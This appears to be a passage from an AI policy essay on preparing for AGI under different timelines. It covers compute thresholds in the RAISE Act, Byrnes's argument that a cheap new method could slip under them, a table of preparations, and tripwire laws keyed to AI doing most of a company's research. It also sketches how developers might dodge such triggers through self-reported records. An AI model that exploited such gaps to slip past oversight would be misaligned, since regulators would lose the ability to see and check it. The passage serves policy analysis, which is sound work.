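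The RAISE Act shows how large the gap could be. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its stricter duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Byrnes estimates that the new method would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold. Lowering the threshold that far would cover a huge number of ordinary research projects.

Byrnes also doubts that anyone will regulate the early work, in which researchers experiment with small models and publish the results. Campaigns against AI may even help these researchers. The campaigns attack language models, so a researcher trying to replace language models with something more powerful can sincerely claim to be on the same side.

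He sees one way to slow the final stage, which is for a group with a large lead and secret methods to use that lead for testing. He thinks this would gain months at best, so the safety work has to happen while the method still looks irrelevant.

This is a good argument against relying on compute thresholds alone, but it doesn't justify giving up on regulation. If the first version of the new method were inefficient, it would need a large data centre and the laws would apply. The research feedback loop also seems a more likely route to a sudden jump, and it would start inside companies that the laws already cover. Even then, there would be little time to respond. New York will ask large developers for quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so it would receive only about two from each developer during a six-month takeoff.

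### What to prepare now

Toby Ord advises planning for both early and late arrival of AGI. This is easier when planners sort preparations by how long they take and how long they stay useful.

| Preparation | If AGI comes within about three years | If it comes in ten to twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Fast incident reporting, outside evaluators, powers to halt a model | essential | still useful if lawmakers update the details |
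| Officials who understand AI and can use it | useful | useful |
| Emergency plans agreed with today's leading companies | very useful | mostly out of date |
| New treaties and international bodies | probably unfinished | possibly the most important preparation |
| Training a new generation of safety researchers | too slow to help much | very useful |
| Safety research on brain-like AI | little use if language models get there first | essential if a new method is needed |

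The measures in the first two rows are worth funding under every timeline, even if AGI takes decades, because they also help with the AI that exists now. It makes sense to put them into law while the public is interested, since warnings may lose credibility if AI goes through a slump.

Slow projects can still be worth starting. The invented forecaster from the beginning had a median of seven years until AGI. On her figures, a law that takes 19 months has about a 92% chance of being in force before AGI arrives, and one that takes as long as the EU AI Act has about a 52% chance. A government with those odds should start the slower law but shouldn't depend on it.

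Governments can also build part of the fire alarm that Yudkowsky says is missing. A law could require a regulator to review a company's work when a sign chosen in advance appears, such as AI leading more than half of the company's research or the company failing to report an incident on time. People would still disagree about what the sign meant, but the law would already have set the response, just as people know what to do when a fire alarm rings even if they aren't sure there is a fire.

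Companies would have reasons to avoid triggering a threshold based on how much of their research AI does. Measuring that share depends on the companies' own records, so outside evaluators would need access to those records long before a company neared the threshold.

Yudkowsky suggests that people who would rather leave the problem until later spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best plan they can think of for making AGI safe, and publish it. A government could similarly rehearse what it would do with a month's warning, then fix whatever stopped it from acting in time.
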